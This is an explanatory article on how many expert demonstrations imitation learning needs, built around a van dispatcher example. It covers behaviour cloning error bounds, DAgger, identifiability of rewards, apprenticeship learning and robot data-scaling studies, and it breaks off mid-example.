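# How many expert demonstrations it takes to pin down a decision policy

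## Deciding what the demonstrations have to settle

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of someone acting competently. Engineers use it where demonstrating the right behaviour is easier than writing a score that rewards it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving cars as far back as 1988, helicopter flight, robot control and game playing among its uses. The same problem arises when a developer fine-tunes a language model on expert-written answers.

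The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the learner copies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word "demonstration" for a record of both the situation the expert faced and the action the expert took. How many demonstrations are enough depends on what the learner must get right afterwards, and for some purposes no number is enough.

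### A dispatcher and her vans

Suppose a repair firm runs four vans. When a customer calls, a dispatcher sees each van's distance and the cost of sending it, and she always sends the nearest. Trips cost the same flat rate per kilometre whichever van goes, so in every logged call the nearest van is also the cheapest. She is about to retire, and the firm wants software that will do the job as she did.

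A demonstration can be a single line of the log or a whole shift, which is also called a trajectory. The number of decisions in a trajectory is its horizon, H, so a shift with forty calls has H = 40. Her earlier decisions can affect later ones, because a van she sends across the river at nine o'clock may still be there at ten.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. "Send the nearest van" is a policy. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action to represent what the expert is trying to achieve, such as minus the minutes the customer waits or minus the pounds the trip costs. The log doesn't record this number. A policy's expected total reward, which Foster and colleagues write as J, is the sum of the rewards over the H decisions of a shift, averaged over many shifts. The performance gap is the expert's J minus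 the learner's J. It compares the software with this particular dispatcher, who may be far from the best possible.

Real experts slip, and a theory of learning from them needs some account of how. A common one is the softmax expert, who picks better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the probability of action a in situation s as

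π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of the action plus the value of whatever it makes possible later. The number λ, often called the temperature, sets how careless the expert is. If sending one van has a value of −10 and sending another −12, a dispatcher with λ = 2 picks the better of the two 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.5 she picks it 98 per cent of the time, and at λ = 20 she is close to tossing a coin.

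### Too few records, and records of the wrong kind

Suppose that on one call in a hundred, every van is already out on a job and the dispatcher has to pull one off it. A log of fifty calls has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such case, which would leave software trained on it with no example of what to do. Logging more calls fixes this kind of gap, since the chance of missing every such case drops below 5 per cent with 299 calls and below 1 per cent with 500.

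Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring an error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of reward. Once the learner has that many demonstrations, its average reward must be within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ, for every expert and every mix of situations that the assumptions allow. A claim such as "two thousand demonstrations suffice" is therefore incomplete without an ε, a δ and a list of assumptions.

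Telling "nearest" from "cheapest" is a different problem. Both policies pick the same van on every line of the log, and they would still match if the firm logged another million calls under the same flat rate. The dispatcher's mistakes wouldn't help either. Cost is a fixed multiple of distance, so a softmax dispatcher who chooses by distance and one who chooses by cost make the same mistakes equally often once the temperature is rescaled.

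Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to a thought experiment the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1949. Suppose the analyst knows the full probability distribution that generates the observations, which no finite sample could supply. Anything still unknown is a problem of identification. Here, identifiability means that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Manski says that more data of the same kind cannot resolve an identification problem, and that only better data can reduce it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) opens with the practical point that what one can learn from data logically comes before how to learn it. For a firm, this means working out what its logs can reveal before budgeting for ten thousand lines of them.

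For the dispatcher, better data could be a single call in which a bridge toll makes the nearest van cost six pounds more to send than one slightly further away. One such record is enough to distinguish the two policies if she always follows her rule, but it takes several if she is a softmax expert.

The same difficulty has already appeared in robotics. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot-control model on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with one written instruction, and the other always paired viewpoint B with a second instruction. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first, because it had learned to go by the camera position. Its success rate on such swapped combinations was only 0.2, but rose to 0.75 after the researchers added demonstrations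 with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints.

A dataset can be large and varied and still leave out the one comparison that matters. Larger models had the same fault despite training on more data. Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled robot dataset of more than a million episodes, kept picking up a coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel. The wrong kind of variety made the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulated test from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

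### Predicting her choices, matching her results, recovering her aims

Whether the tie between "nearest" and "cheapest" does any harm depends on what the firm wants from the software.

At a minimum, the firm could want to predict her choices correctly on calls like those in the log. Learning a policy by predicting the expert's action from the situation is called behaviour cloning. The firm can check the predictions by holding back some log lines and counting the errors. The tie between the two policies is harmless here, since both predict every line. The data must include enough calls to cover most ordinary situations.

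Matching her results is usually harder, because each mistake the software makes can affect later calls. If it picks the right van on 95 per cent of calls and its mistakes fall at random, it will get through a forty-call shift without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time. After a mistake, the vans are not where she would have put them, and the next call may be one that the log does not cover. She never let all four vans end up on the same side of the river, for example, so the log does not show how she would have recovered. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, concludes more generally that a low error in imitating actions does not guarantee success when the policy runs. To match her results, the firm may need records of recoveries from bad positions, which a competent expert seldom produces.

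There is an exception to this ranking: matching the expert's results can take fewer demonstrations than predicting her actions when many actions are equally good. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem with millions of correct write-ups. A learner needs to produce only one of them, and has no reason to reproduce one expert's phrasing or spacing. Similarly, if three vans stand in the same yard, the firm does not care which one the expert would have chosen. Matching results is still the more demanding target when each situation has one right move and the chain of decisions is long.

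Recovering her aims is even harder. Suppose the firm buys two electric vans that are cheap to run, or the council introduces the bridge toll. A policy of sending the nearest van and a policy of sending the cheapest would now make different choices, yet both fit the log. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's famous 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. He argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model of the old rules fails just when someone needs it. To predict what the dispatcher would do under the toll, the firm has to know what she was trying to achieve. Inferring a reward function that makes an expert's behaviour sensible is called inverse reinforcement learning, and a later section covers the proofs that such a reward is generally not unique.

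How precisely the expert's aims must be known depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inferred reward must be the expert's true one if the purpose is to understand what the expert wants, but not if it is only to imitate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by giving each use its own measure of loss. The loss for imitation is the difference in total reward between the learned policy and the expert's. The loss for planning in a changed environment is the shortfall from the best total reward achievable there. The loss for learning the reward itself is the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. A dataset can therefore be sufficient for imitation but useless for the other two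 purposes.

A firm can therefore be unable to identify the reward and still have no problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this ambiguity as harmless whenever all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use. If the flat rate per kilometre lasts as long as the software does, it doesn't matter whether the reward favours the nearest option or the cheapest. But to rely on this, someone has to predict correctly that the flat rate will last.

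### Policy classes, reward classes and priors

Learning from demonstrations requires assumptions. Manski describes empirical inference as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. In imitation learning, the main assumption is which policies the learner treats as possible before it sees any demonstrations.

A policy class is the set of policies on that list. The firm might allow just two, "nearest" and "cheapest", or it might allow any table that assigns one of the four vans to each of forty districts, which makes 4⁴⁰ policies, about a million billion billion. In the guarantees that Foster and colleagues work with, the number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. The logarithm for the tables is eighty times the logarithm for the pair, so the same record of calls could be plentiful for an engineer who allows only the pair and far too short for one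 who allows any table. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual advice, that the model should be rich enough to capture the expert's behaviour and no richer than the available data can support.

Cutting the class down to save data may exclude the expert's policy. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, show this with an artificial production planner who maximises financial return but never makes more than five products at one site. When they used 500 of the planner's decisions to fit a model that could not express the five-product rule, it gave equal weight to return and to two considerations the planner ignored. When the rule was among the candidates, the same 500 decisions were enough to bring the prediction error below 0.005 and to show that return dominated.

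Their test on real delivery drivers, which used 6,112 Amazon routes for training, gave a less dramatic result. Drivers systematically depart from the quickest tour, tending to finish one zone before starting the next. A model that could include a preference for this habit scored about 7 per cent better than one that could only adjust the cost of travel between zones. The model without the preference also moved between the larger groups of zones at least 24 per cent more often than the drivers.

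A reward class is the corresponding list of reward functions. It can be much shorter than the policy class it implies. "Minimise waiting time" is one reward function, but every habit of choosing among equally close vans is a separate policy that is optimal for it. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the expert acts optimally, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class, and they build a learner for which the number of demonstrations needed depends only on the size of the reward class. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare the counts for an expert who randomises. The count for behaviour cloning contains the logarithm of the policy class's size, while the count for their own method, which also lets the learner practise in the environment, has the same form with the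 reward class in place of the policy class. If the firm already knows that she minimises waiting time, the reward class has one member, the logarithm of its size is zero, and a firm that can simulate its own vans hardly needs her log.

A prior says how plausible the learner holds each rule on the list to be before it sees the examples. Where the data can discriminate, enough of them usually swamp it. Where they cannot, it decides everything. If the learner begins by thinking "nearest" three times as plausible as "cheapest", and both predict every record perfectly, then after a million records it still thinks "nearest" exactly three times as plausible. The prior is also all that stands against "nearest until the end of this year, cheapest from then on", which fits the log just as well. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of rule famous in 1955 with colours that switch at a future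 date.)

Few engineers write such a prior down, but a neural network comes with one anyway. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents in a maze for reaching an object that always had the same colour and shape, such as a red cross. When the agents then had to choose between an object with the same colour and one with the same shape, they tended to choose the one with the same shape. Nothing in training favoured shape, so the preference came from the network and the way it learns. These agents learned by trial and error, but the same reasoning applies to learning from demonstrations. In the robot experiment by Xing and colleagues, the built-in preference first hurt, because the model relied on the camera, and later helped. Their extra demonstrations still allowed a policy that follows the instruction for the third object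 and the camera for the other two, but the network did not learn it, presumably because it is more contrived.

People have long assumed that the simpler rule is the true one, but Manski says he knows of no serious foundation for this. That may be too severe for a case like the robot's, where the result could be tested, but it is a fair warning to anyone who cannot run the test. Lazzati and Metelli do without a prior. They keep every reward function that fits the data and choose the option whose worst result across those functions is least bad. In the bridge toll case, the firm would pick the van whose worst result, in minutes or in pounds, is least bad. It would first have to decide how many pounds a minute is worth, so it might do better to ask the dispatcher before she retires.

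## Counting the demonstrations needed to copy the expert's actions

Suppose the repair firm only wants software that sends the vans its dispatcher would have sent, whatever her aims were. Behaviour cloning treats each line of the log as a training example, with the situation (where the vans are, who is calling, what time it is) as the input and the van she sent as the right answer. The engineer picks a policy class and a loss, which is a penalty for predicting the dispatcher's choice badly. A computer then searches the class for the policy with the smallest total penalty over the log, and the firm uses that policy.

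The simplest loss adds one point each time the policy's choice differs from the expert's. A very common alternative is the log loss, which adds log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the van she sent. The loss is 0.11 if the policy gave her choice a probability of 90 per cent, 2.3 if it gave 10 per cent, and infinite if it ruled her choice out. The policy with the smallest total log loss is the one that gives her recorded choices the highest probability. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss.

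### How one slip leads to another

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, retell the standard argument for how much it can cost when a wrong choice leaves the software in a position the log does not cover. Let each decision be worth at most one point, and let w be the chance of a wrong choice at each decision. Assume the worst about mistakes, namely that after the first one the software is lost and earns nothing for the rest of the shift. It makes its first mistake at decision t with probability w(1 − w)^(t−1), and then loses H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over the shift gives

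expected loss = Σ w(1 − w)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ wH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the horizon until it nears H, the most there is to lose. With w at 1 per cent and a shift of 40 calls, the sum comes to 7.2 points out of 40. If each mistake cost only its own point, the loss would be 0.4. Doubling the shift to 80 calls raises the loss to 25.3 points, three and a half times as much.

The simplest policy class is a table with a separate entry for every situation at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, an entry is correct once the log contains that situation at that step, so all the mistakes come from situations the log has missed. A situation that occurs with frequency f at a given step is missing from N trajectories with probability (1 − f)^N. It therefore adds f(1 − f)^N to the error rate w, and this product never exceeds 0.37/N. With S possible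 situations, w is at most about 0.37 S/N. Substituting this into the sum above gives a performance gap of order SH²/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning achieves this rate and that no other method improves on it in the worst case. In their hard cases, the learner has no information about what the expert would do in the missed situations or where each action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the trajectory. A 2010 example by Ross and Bagnell had seemed to show something similar, but it applies only to a learner that errs at a fixed rate. Behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after one trajectory. If the expert randomises, the average gap grows by no more than a factor of log N. If the expert is deterministic, knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action reduces the H² to H^(3/2) or better.

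### Having the expert correct the learner

If the problem is that the log lacks examples of recovering from the software's own mistakes, the firm could collect some. DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues published in 2011, does this in rounds. The software handles a shift while the dispatcher records which van she would have sent to each call. The engineer adds her choices to the training data and retrains the policy, and the new version handles the next shift. The new examples therefore cover the situations that the software's own decisions lead to.

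Foster and colleagues give the gap for DAgger as μH log(M)/N, where M is the number of policies in the class and N now counts rounds. The factor μ, which measures how recoverable mistakes are, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a bad choice of van never loses more than two points, however long the shift, then μ = 2 and the gap grows in proportion to H instead of H².

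The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues still applies to learners that query the expert live. In the cases used to prove it, one wrong action can ruin the whole trajectory, so μ is about as large as H and live queries lose their advantage. Live correction is therefore worthwhile only where the learner can recover from its mistakes.

### Counting whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the H² in the bound for behaviour cloning comes from counting mistakes one decision at a time. For years it had seemed to result from learning from recorded data alone.

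Suppose the dispatcher never varies, and her policy is one of the M deterministic policies in the class. Consider a rival policy that would disagree with her at least once in a share q of all shifts. It agrees with every one of N logged shifts with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most exp(−qN). Since there are at most M such rivals, the chance that any of them survives the log is at most M exp(−qN). So with probability 1 − δ, every policy that fits the whole log has

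q ≤ ln(M/δ)/N.

When the software runs alone, it follows exactly the path she would have followed until it first disagrees with her, so it departs from her in the same share q of shifts. In each of those shifts it can lose at most the entire return, R. The performance gap is therefore at most R ln(M/δ)/N, with no separate factor for the horizon.

The older argument combines two pessimistic assumptions that cannot both hold. Its estimate of the error rate per decision is tight only if the mistakes are concentrated in a few shifts that go wrong from start to finish, while its estimate of the damage is tight only if the mistakes are spread out, with one near the start of each bad shift.

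Foster and colleagues prove the same rate, with a leading constant of 8, for log-loss cloning, which allows an imperfect fit. The effect of the horizon then depends on whether all steps share one rule. In the table below, M is the number of policies in the class when all steps share one rule, and m is the number of candidate rules per step when each step has its own.

| | One rule shared across steps | A separate rule for each step |
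|---|---|---|
| Total return at most R, whatever the horizon | R log M / N | HR log m / N |
| Up to one point per decision, so R = H | H log M / N | H² log m / N |

The bottom right entry is the rate of Rajaraman and colleagues, and it shows why the two papers agree. Their learner keeps a separate table for each step, so what it learns about the first call of the day doesn't help with the thirtieth. With m possible rules for each step, there are m^H complete policies. The logarithm of that number is H log m, which restores the second factor of H. By contrast, a dispatcher who sends the nearest van whatever the time of day uses one rule for every step. Nearly all applied imitation learning also assumes a single rule, since one neural network usually handles every step.

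When all time steps share one rule, live correction no longer helps in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate policies and easily repaired mistakes, in which every method, live or not, has a gap of order H/N. But they also construct problems where live access helps for other reasons. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but a simple second move can correct any first move. A learner working from records has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it, learn the correction and finish within a few episodes.

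All of this assumes that the class contains the expert's policy. If even the best policy in the class fails to match a fraction w of the expert's decisions, a learner that counts mismatches can lose as much as RHw, no matter how many demonstrations it has.

### A worked count

An example task has 100 situations, 4 actions and 50 decisions per trajectory, and we allow a loss of 5 per cent of the maximum return, R. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, the loss is R ln(M)/N, where M is the number of policies and N is the number of demonstrations. Setting this equal to 0.05R gives N = 20 ln(M).

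| What the learner treats as possible | ln M | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidate rules | 6.9 | about 140 |
| Any table from situations to actions, shared across steps | 139 | about 2,800 |
| A separate table for each of the 50 steps | 6,931 | about 139,000 |

All three rows use the same task and expert but different policy classes. Rajaraman and colleagues' formula gives 100,000 for the last row, close to the figure in the table, because their bound does not depend on the number of actions.

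Requiring 95 per cent confidence adds only 60 trajectories to each row. The constants matter more, since the factor of 8 from the log-loss theorem raises the middle row to about 23,000. The first two rows don't depend on the horizon because the tolerance is a percentage. If the tolerance were instead a fixed 2.5 points per shift, doubling the length of the shift would double the number of trajectories needed.

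These guarantees cover the worst case, in which important situations rarely come up. Many tasks need fewer demonstrations. If each decision were equally likely to fall in any of the 100 situations, the 1,000 decisions in 20 trajectories would almost certainly include every situation. A consistent expert's table would then be complete after 20 trajectories instead of 2,800. An engineer who knows how often the rare cases occur can use that to get a much better estimate than the general formula gives.

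### Experts who vary their choices

Eliminating every policy that does not match the log works only if the expert is consistent. When she randomises, a single record rules out very little, and the learner has to estimate probabilities. Foster and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the gap then shrinks with the square root of N, as R√(log M/N). For the 1,000 candidate rules, this raises the number of trajectories needed from about 140 to about 2,800. If each decision is worth up to one point and the allowed loss in points is fixed, the number again grows with H², even when one rule serves for all steps. Live queries to the expert do not remove this growth in general.

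The worst case arises only when the expert chooses randomly between actions that differ in value. The full bound contains a variance term that sums, over the steps, the squared difference between the value of her action and the average value of her actions in that situation. If she tosses a coin between two vans that would do equally well, the term is zero and the faster rate applies. The term is large if she sometimes picks a van that is much worse or much better than her usual choice.

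### Testing the horizon claim

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in two standard simulated tasks. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. A trained neural network that always chose the same action in a given state served as the expert, and a new network of the same design learned from its trajectories. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's return the same. For a given number of trajectories, the gap between the expert's return and the learner's hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because a longer trajectory contains more decisions to learn from.

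The gap did grow in two other tasks, closing a string of nested brackets in the right order and steering a car around obstacles, though only mildly for the car. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer, so the learner needs a larger class of policies. The expert networks' weights also grew with task length, especially for the brackets. So a longer task can require more demonstrations even when one rule is shared across all steps, if the longer task is also harder.

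The tests favoured the learner, which had the same design as its expert and so could always represent the expert's policy. The results support the claim about the horizon, but they don't show how often a learner's policy class contains a human expert's policy.

### When the actions are continuous

The argument that eliminates rival policies depends on the learner matching the expert exactly. A learner can do this when the action is a countable quantity, such as a number of vans, but almost never when it is continuous, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner can estimate a smooth curve from N exact readings with an error of order 1/N and still have the exact value wrong at nearly every point.

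Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which small inaccuracies grow large, although the conditions look benign. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with nobody in control. Any learner whose policy is also smooth and deterministic (or smooth with a fixed amount of noise added) can still end up with an error over H steps that is at least 1.05^H times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps, 131 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

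The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose corrections suit that system but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safer, but then it would not be copying the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random commands performed worse than the learned policies at first, but better than all of them by the end.

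Several changes invalidate this construction. The policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking), or it can be a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can represent several different ways of acting. Both are common in robotics, and both reduced the error in the simulation. Plain behaviour cloning also succeeds when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which is a reason to record an expert starting from awkward positions. If the system itself is unstable, however, the error grows exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations.

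Another way around the problem is to round each action to the nearest of a fixed set of values, which makes the actions countable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that this restores the earlier rates, H log M/N for a consistent expert and H√(log M/N) for one who randomises, provided the system is stable and the rounded policies respond smoothly to changes in the situation. Rounding also adds its own error, which can grow with H² and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

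The rounding method also matters. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error everywhere, but a scheme learned from the data can have a tiny average error on the expert's trajectories and still fail when the policy is run. Cao and Xie construct an example in which such a scheme loses a constant share of the return even with unlimited demonstrations.

### When the learner should not copy the expert's mistakes

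So far the learner has had to match everything the expert does, including her lapses. A firm might prefer a policy that acts as the dispatcher would without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a simple model of this problem in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. At each step the expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise does something else. The learner has to match the clean policy but observes only the noisy one.

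The number of recorded trajectories needed grows by a factor of about (1 − η)^(−H−2), even if the learner knows the noise rate η and what the noise looks like. With H = 50 decisions and a noise rate of 10 per cent, that factor is about 240, which raises the number needed for 1,000 candidate rules from 140 to about 33,000. Only about one trajectory in 200 would reach the end without a lapse, and in the worst case only those few show what the noise-free expert does late in the task. At a noise rate of 20 per cent, the factor exceeds 100,000.

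Live correction avoids this problem because the learner's own actions determine the trajectory, so a wrong answer from the expert spoils only one label in the shift. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed then grows only polynomially with the horizon. It does not grow with the horizon if the expert would act consistently without lapses, and the lapses are neither too frequent nor concentrated on one action. In the same example, with lapses spread evenly over the four actions, their formula gives about 180 rounds, again ignoring constants.

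Without such conditions, the problem may have no solution. If the dispatcher sends van A half the time and van B the other half, and we know nothing about her lapses, we cannot tell which choice is the lapse, however many of her decisions we watch.

One experiment tested the idea on a network that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out its working. With an expert that made no errors, learning from recorded examples was the fastest method. In a second test, the expert had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each symbol, and everything it wrote after an error was also wrong. The learner then learned nothing from copying the records, even after more than a million expert interactions. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores answers the student generates, also failed, so live access to the expert was not enough on its own. The paper's own variant, in which the student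 always follows its most probable choice while it practises, reached perfect accuracy.

### What robot learning curves add

Robotics researchers have directly measured how success grows with data. In the best-known study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers then trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested them in rooms and on objects that were not in the training data.

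Adding new rooms and objects improved performance far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting, which soon stopped helping. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of different rooms and objects. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of room and object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Thirty-two pairs with 50 demonstrations each gave success rates of around 90 per cent. Four people then used the same recipe to collect the data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in an afternoon.

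This is consistent with the theory, because the N in the formulas counts independent draws from the situations in which the policy will have to work. Fifty demonstrations of pouring in one kitchen are fifty draws of how to pour but only one draw of a kitchen. A firm that plans to use a robot in a thousand kitchens should therefore look first at how many kitchens its demonstrations cover.

The recipe depends on a vision model already trained on a large collection of images. With the same demonstrations, the policy scored 0.90 on pouring water using this model, but 0.03 using a network of the same size without that training. Raising an already high score also takes much more data. Lin and colleagues extrapolated a line through six data points and predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times the 32 that gave 0.93.

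Later work supports the main finding. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on first-person video of skilled work, describes a 2025 study by Black and colleagues that spread a fixed amount of data over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and at 104 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies and again found that with more objects, fewer demonstrations were needed per object. Doubling the number of objects cut the shortfall by about 40 per cent, although the trend departed from a pure power law as scores neared the maximum. The survey *Physical AI* calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in the field, but warns that controlled studies are still rare.

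*Geometric Entropy* (2026) finds that as the expert's paths become more diverse across demonstrations, imitation first improves and then gets worse. So a firm collecting data should vary the kitchens freely but be more careful about varying the expert's technique.

All these studies concern new surroundings, but Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, kept the surroundings fixed and measured how many demonstrations a simulated arm needs to do a task accurately. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N, but more slowly than the 1/N that the theory gives for a consistent expert. When the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with 10 mm of clearance, the exponent was −0.72, so halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm, the exponent was −0.19, and halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many. The theory's conditions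 do not hold here, because the actions are continuous and the scripted expert knew the exact position of every object while the learner had only camera images.

Lin et al. and Xu et al. both found that the average squared error in predicting the expert's actions did not reliably predict whether the robot succeeded. In Foster et al.'s Walker2d experiment, log loss on held-out trajectories tracked performance well, while squared error tracked it less closely.

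Xu and colleagues also fitted a curve for the number of demonstrations needed at each level of precision. In their standard set-up, the number grows without bound as the clearance shrinks towards 2.35 mm. This limit is extrapolated from clearances of 4 mm and more, and each data point comes from a single training run. The limit changed with the expert and the cameras. A careful expert who made small adjustments at the mouth of the hole succeeded about 98 per cent of the time at 5 mm, while a bolder one who pushed the peg straight in succeeded only about half the time. Yet training on the bolder expert's successes lowered the limit to 1.27 mm, because the images showed more clearly what the arm should do next. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit to 3.85 mm, so the fitted curve gives no number of demonstrations that would be enough for a 3 mm clearance without that camera.

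## Counting the demonstrations needed to match the expert's results

Suppose the dispatcher also texts each customer to say when the van will arrive. The log holds one message per customer, though dozens of other wordings would have worked just as well.

Joshi and colleagues show that matching her results can take far fewer demonstrations than copying her wording. In the extreme case, where every wording is acceptable, the firm can match her results with no demonstrations, but no fixed number guarantees a good copy of her choices. Suppose the log has m messages, there are 2m equally common types of customer, and she uses one of two wordings for each type, with her choice for one type unrelated to her choices for the others. The log covers at most half the types. For the rest, a guess at her wording is right half the time, so the copy is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

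### Doing as well under every possible reward

In apprenticeship learning, the learner tries to earn as much reward as the expert without knowing the reward function. It looks for a policy that does as well as the expert under every reward function that is still possible. The true reward function is one of these, so the learner doesn't need to identify it.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For the dispatcher, the features might be minutes of waiting, kilometres driven and hours of overtime. Suppose her average shift has 600 minutes of waiting, 90 kilometres of driving and one hour of overtime. Software with the same three averages earns the same average reward as she does, whatever the weights. If the averages differ and the absolute values of the weights add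 up to at most one, the difference in average reward is no larger than the largest difference among the three averages.

Their method finds such a policy in rounds. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms every policy collected so far, computes the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the set. It stops when the expert's lead is at most ε under any weights. A mixture of the collected policies then performs within ε of the expert under all weights. The weights it finds only expose differences between the learner and the expert, and they need not resemble her true aims.

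Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 16,384 cells whose reward depended on 64 regions. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while copying the expert's action in each cell took far more. They also recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles. In the style that tried to hit other cars, the expert spent 12 per cent of the time in collisions and the learned policy 13 per cent, but the expert spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy only 32 per cent. A person also chose each learned policy by inspecting the candidates from 30 rounds, so the driving test is weaker evidence than the grid test.

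Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The learner can always do at least as well as the expert, because every reward the opponent might choose has an optimal policy.

The game-playing learner can even outperform the expert if the engineer knows which features are good and which are bad. In a driving simulation, one expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions a second. The method of Abbeel and Ng reproduced that rate, while the game-playing learner drove at the same speed with 0.5 collisions a second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash, and the game-playing learner drove at medium speed with no collisions. It behaved identically when it had no expert to learn from, so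 in that case its performance came entirely from the engineer's knowledge of the features.

The two papers also give different counts. The number of trajectories that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient is

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and γ is a discount factor, slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. In Syed and Schapire's bound, k appears only inside the logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence, going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the first count by about 14 and the second by about 1.4. Syed and Schapire believed that their sharper analysis also applied to the older method. Both counts are much higher than the methods need in practice, as a later section shows.

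Neither guarantee covers a feature that the engineer left out. If the dispatcher also avoids sending tired drivers on long trips, software that matches her on waiting, distance and overtime may still do worse than she does.

### A short list of standards

Joshi and colleagues return to the case of a single question with many right answers. They replace the weighted features with a finite list of possible reward functions. In the text message example, each reward function is a possible standard for what counts as acceptable. They make no assumption about how the expert chooses among acceptable answers.

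If there are 100 types of customer and ten acceptable messages for each, 10¹⁰⁰ different policies meet a single standard without ever making a mistake. In the other direction, the engineer can turn M candidate policies into just M standards, each accepting only the messages that one policy might send. If the dispatcher follows one of these policies and sends only acceptable messages, a learner that meets the standard written for her policy also meets the true standard. A guarantee for a list of 1,000 standards therefore also covers a list of 1,000 policies, provided the expert makes no mistakes.

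Minimising log loss, also called maximum likelihood, requires a policy class. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural ways of building one from a list of standards fail.

The first way turns each standard into a policy that picks at random among the messages it accepts. Suppose there is one type of customer and two possible standards:

- Standard A accepts 20 messages.
- Standard B accepts 21 messages, only one of which A also accepts.

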